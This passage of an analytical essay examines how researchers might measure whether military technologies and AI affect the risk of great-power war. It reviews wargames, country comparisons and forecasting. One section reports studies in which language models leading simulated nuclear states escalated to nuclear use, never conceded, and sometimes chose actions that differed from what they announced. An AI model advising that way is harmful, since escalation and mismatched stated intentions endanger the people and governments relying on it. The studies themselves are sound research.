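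Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a much larger experiment, involving nuclear weapons, in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. They recruited 580 players and formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equal rival. Some teams had a cyberweapon that could stop the rival from launching its nuclear weapons. Some learned that the rival had such a weapon against them. Others were in both situations, or neither.

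In the first scenario, the rival stirs up an uprising and takes over a border region. In the second, it invades and prepares its nuclear forces. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, though some put them on alert:

| The team's situation | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Has a cyberweapon | 41% | 21% |
| Has a cyberweapon and is vulnerable to one | 38% | 11% |
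| Is vulnerable to a cyberweapon | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Every team that used nuclear weapons had a cyberweapon. If the four groups were about the same size, there were roughly nine such teams, and the chance that all of them had a cyberweapon by luck is about 1 in 700. The difference between 21 and 11 percent is about three teams, so it could easily be luck.

Many players on the vulnerable teams said the vulnerability made them more cautious. Many people would have expected these teams to be the most dangerous, because they had reason to fire before the rival disabled their weapons. The players' caution fits Fearon's suggestion that doubts about hacked computers could be a mild force for peace when both sides share them. Teams with the cyberweapon often combined it with plans to destroy the rival's nuclear forces, which supports his worry about a one-sided advantage.

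The players also seemed to trust cyberweapons too much. In the second scenario, a little over 30 percent of the teams without a cyberweapon still included an attack on the rival's nuclear command system in their plans. Some vulnerable teams raised the risk of an accidental launch by giving junior commanders authority to fire or proposing automatic retaliation.

Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyberweapon more powerful than a real one would probably be, so the experiment shows how people might act if they believed they had such a weapon, but not whether AI could build one. The teams also had no live opponent, so they never had to respond to the consequences of their plans.

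The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, tested the effect of AI more directly. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, experienced national security officials and analysts played crisis games in 2023 with different information about how advanced their rival's AI was. The information had no observable effect on their strategies. AI may matter less in a crisis than many writers think, but the players may also have had little idea what a rival's AI could do. People who have seen AI used in a war might react differently.

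The format of an experiment can change its result. *Evidence of the unthinkable* compares a survey with a wargame on whether nuclear weapons tailored for limited use make escalation more likely. They did in the survey, but the effect was smaller in the wargame. Lin-Greenberg's similar results in both formats are therefore reassuring.

Players may also behave differently from real leaders. Lin-Greenberg notes that the low stakes of a game may make players more willing to take risks. His players were planning a military response, while a president would also have to think about voters, allies and the economy. These differences matter less when comparing two versions of the same game, because they affect both. So experiments are better at showing whether a technology makes people more or less likely to escalate than at showing how likely war is.

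### What language models do in simulated crises

Language models can play far more games than people can. Researchers have used them as substitutes for human leaders, to learn how those leaders might behave, and also to learn what the models themselves would recommend if governments asked them for advice. These two purposes are easy to confuse.

In an early test in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run simulated countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts a simulated crisis over Taiwan. They told the models to act as much like people as possible, but the models could still be more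 aggressive than the experts.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action that could be different. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level:

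| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level, and the game randomly raised it to simulate an accident. No model made a concession, even when losing. Threats also usually failed, since opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

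GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A safety test without a deadline would have made the model look much more cautious than it was. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so Payne could not completely separate the effect of the deadline from the effects of those differences.

The length of Payne's games could explain much of why these models seem far more willing to use nuclear weapons than the human teams that Schneider and colleagues studied. Only 9 percent of the human teams used them in the more serious scenario, but each team made one plan, while Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. As a rough comparison, a player with a 9 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would have a 78 percent chance of using them at least once in 16 turns, which is within the range for the three models.

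Models look more restrained when they answer a single question. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to scenarios written by experts. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. The models chose either to use nuclear weapons or to threaten to use them between 8 percent of the time (ERNIE) and 23 percent (GLM), both Chinese models.

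The answers were also unstable. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Models chose a nuclear threat or attack 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. That gap may be a reasonable reflection of how the two countries differ, but Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare it with.

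League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the rules of a game may matter more than the model. In their own game, models playing two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute kept finding ways to avoid war, even after one country received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models started using nuclear weapons. The researchers ran each version only a few times. Their game also let the models invent their own moves instead of choosing from a list, as in Payne's, so they can't say which difference mattered.

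Other researchers suspect that models escalate because they have learned from much more writing about threats and nuclear strategy than about how crises end peacefully. Running the same model more often will not show which explanation is right. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times while the butcher's thumb is on the scale. To settle the question inexpensively, they propose a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, changing only the goals and the way the model chooses its moves.

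Wording can also have a large effect. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models playing out a crisis over Greenland chose escalation 10.7 percent of the time in the ordinary version and 28.6 percent when the instructions emphasised coercion. But in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices by at most 8 percentage points.

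Some researchers use models to test theories about war. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had four models play 320 games in which each player could attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game:

| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players | 65% |
| Three players | 81% |
| Two players who can send messages | 43% |
| Two players who know when the game will end | 100% |

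The three-player result is consistent with the theory that a world with more great powers is more dangerous, but it may have little to do with greater fear or suspicion, because three players have more chances to start a war than two. If each player decided independently and was no more aggressive than before, adding a third would raise the rate of war from 65 to 79 percent. This is only a rough check, since copies of one model do not decide independently.

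The game's instructions also describe attacking while the other side does nothing as the best possible outcome. That is a strange description of a war between nuclear powers, whose leaders would have to worry about retaliation. Chupilkin warns against applying the results directly to real states.

One direct comparison gives little reason to use current models as substitutes for people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students who faced the same crises and choices. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round, but only 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so choosing at random would have matched the students about 17 to 33 percent of the time. The comparison is also limited because the students were not experienced leaders.

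Experiments with models are better evidence about AI advisers than about presidents. The results also apply only to the versions tested, which companies quickly replace. A government that wanted to use a model in a crisis would need to test that exact model with the instructions and documents it would be given. The government would also need to test whether its officials would follow bad advice, because the advice is dangerous only if they do.

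### Comparing countries that adopt a technology at different times

Countries rarely adopt a military technology all at once, so researchers can also compare those that have it with similar countries that don't. For example, if countries that buy armed drones go from 10 disputes a year to 14, while similar countries without them go from 10 to 12, the drones' estimated effect is two extra disputes a year. This assumes that disputes would have risen by two in the first group even without the drones.

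Studying deadly clashes between rival countries could be much faster than waiting for great power wars. Lin-Greenberg reported in 2022 that more than 80 countries operated aerial drones. If 40 countries adopted a new kind of drone, and each had a deadly clash with its main rival once every ten years, researchers would expect four clashes a year, or twenty in five years.

As in the studies of nuclear weapons, the effect of drones is hard to isolate because governments choose when to adopt them. A country that expects trouble with its neighbour has more reason to buy drones, and it would probably have had more disputes than other countries even without them. Researchers can compare countries with similar histories, but they cannot easily measure what each government expected to happen next.

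Comparing incidents between the same two countries avoids some of this problem. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded with airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The governments and their quarrel were the same, so the crew is a plausible explanation for the stronger response. But the jet was also the second aircraft lost in two months, and Russia might have retaliated even if it had been uncrewed.

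Lin-Greenberg reviewed the research on drones and escalation in 2022 and found it mostly theoretical, with limited evidence and mixed conclusions. There was more evidence about cyber operations. Schneider and colleagues report that case studies, experiments and wargames had found little or no sign that these operations make crises more violent.

That may partly reflect when governments use them. Many players in their wargame chose a cyberattack because they thought it was less likely than an airstrike to cause escalation. If real leaders think the same way, they will use cyberattacks most often when they want to keep a crisis under control. Such crises would tend to end peacefully even if the cyberattacks had no effect. Because of secrecy, researchers also may not know when a country acquired a cyberweapon or whether it used one.

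For AI, the comparison would be hardest between the United States and China, because they are only months apart. Smaller countries will adopt it at more varied times, but most have no nuclear weapons. Researchers would also need to study something more specific than "AI", such as a system that lets air defences fire without waiting for a person. A country can deploy such a system on a known date, even if the software behind it changes every few weeks.

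### Forecasts that depend on a condition

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if something else happens. Forecasters might say, for example, that the chance of war between the United States and China within ten years is 7 percent if the two countries sign a treaty on military AI and 17 percent if they don't. These forecasts don't by themselves show that the treaty would prevent more than half of the risk.

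But the same forecasts would make sense if the treaty did nothing. Suppose relations are equally likely to be good or bad. If they are good, the risk of war is 4 percent and the chance of a treaty is 80 percent. If they are bad, both are 20 percent. Then the risk of war is 7.2 percent with a treaty and 16.8 percent without one, only because a treaty is a sign that relations are good.

Metaculus forecasters gave a higher yearly risk of a third world war for the years after AGI, but this result has the same problem. AGI might arrive during a tense race between great powers, and the race could be causing the extra risk. Asking for separate forecasts under good and bad relations between those powers would help, though forecasters would have to agree on what counts as good or bad.

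It is also hard to tell whether the forecasts were any good. If the countries sign the treaty, nobody can check the forecast for a world without one. Great power wars are so rare that checking the other forecast also reveals very little. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a war and 0 for no war, so lower scores are better. After a peaceful year, a forecaster who gave a 1 percent chance of war scores 0.0001 and one who gave 2 percent scores 0.0004.

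That tiny difference is almost no evidence about who understands the risk better, so forecasters face the same shortage of wars as everyone else.

Forecasters can be tested much faster on smaller events, such as whether one country's navy will fire on another's ship this year. Suppose one forecaster gives each of these events a 10 percent chance, another says 20 percent, and the first is right. About 80 unrelated questions, which could all be settled within a year, would usually be enough to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1.

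A good record on such questions is a reason to take someone's forecast of war more seriously, but a person can be good at predicting incidents at sea and still misjudge how often those incidents lead to war. Conditional forecasts are most useful for finding out what informed people expect and for getting them to say in advance what would change their minds. They are not independent evidence that those people are right about AI.

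### What a testable claim would look like

"AI deters war between great powers" is too vague to test, because almost any outcome could fit it. The version below could be proven false within ten years. Its numbers are invented, and researchers would have to replace the baseline with a real count before starting the test.

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Prediction | AI-equipped defences around Taiwan will at least halve the number of military crises there between the United States and China |
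| Technology | At least 10,000 drones that can find and follow ships without a human pilot, based on or near Taiwan |
| Countries | The United States and China |
| Outcome | Incidents near Taiwan in which one country's armed forces fire on, collide with or seize the other's ships or aircraft |
| Counting rules | Leave out coastguards and fishing boats; count incidents less than 30 days apart as one |
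| Baseline | Two crises a year |
| Period | Ten years from the day the 10,000th drone is in place |
| Result in favour | 12 or fewer crises |
| Result against | 16 or more crises |

If the defences had no effect, we would expect 20 crises, with an 84 percent chance of 16 or more. If they halved the rate, we would expect 10, with only about a 5 percent chance of 16 or more. A result of 13, 14 or 15 would not settle the question. If the baseline came from only 20 earlier crises, the uncertain range would be wider, and 10 or fewer should count in favour and about 18 or more against.

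The test must also check whether the remaining crises become more dangerous. If someone dies in 20 percent of crises, as in the older data on uses of force, we would expect four deadly crises in ten years without the defences, and two if the defences halved the number of crises without changing the share that are deadly. Six or more deadly crises should count against the claim even if the total number of crises falls. This safeguard is weak, because if the expected number stayed at four, the chance of seeing six or more would be only about 21 percent.

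Finally, researchers should count the same kinds of incident between the two countries in places far from Taiwan. If crises halve everywhere, better relations are a more likely explanation than the drones. If they fall near Taiwan but rise elsewhere, China may have moved the pressure to places where defences are weaker.
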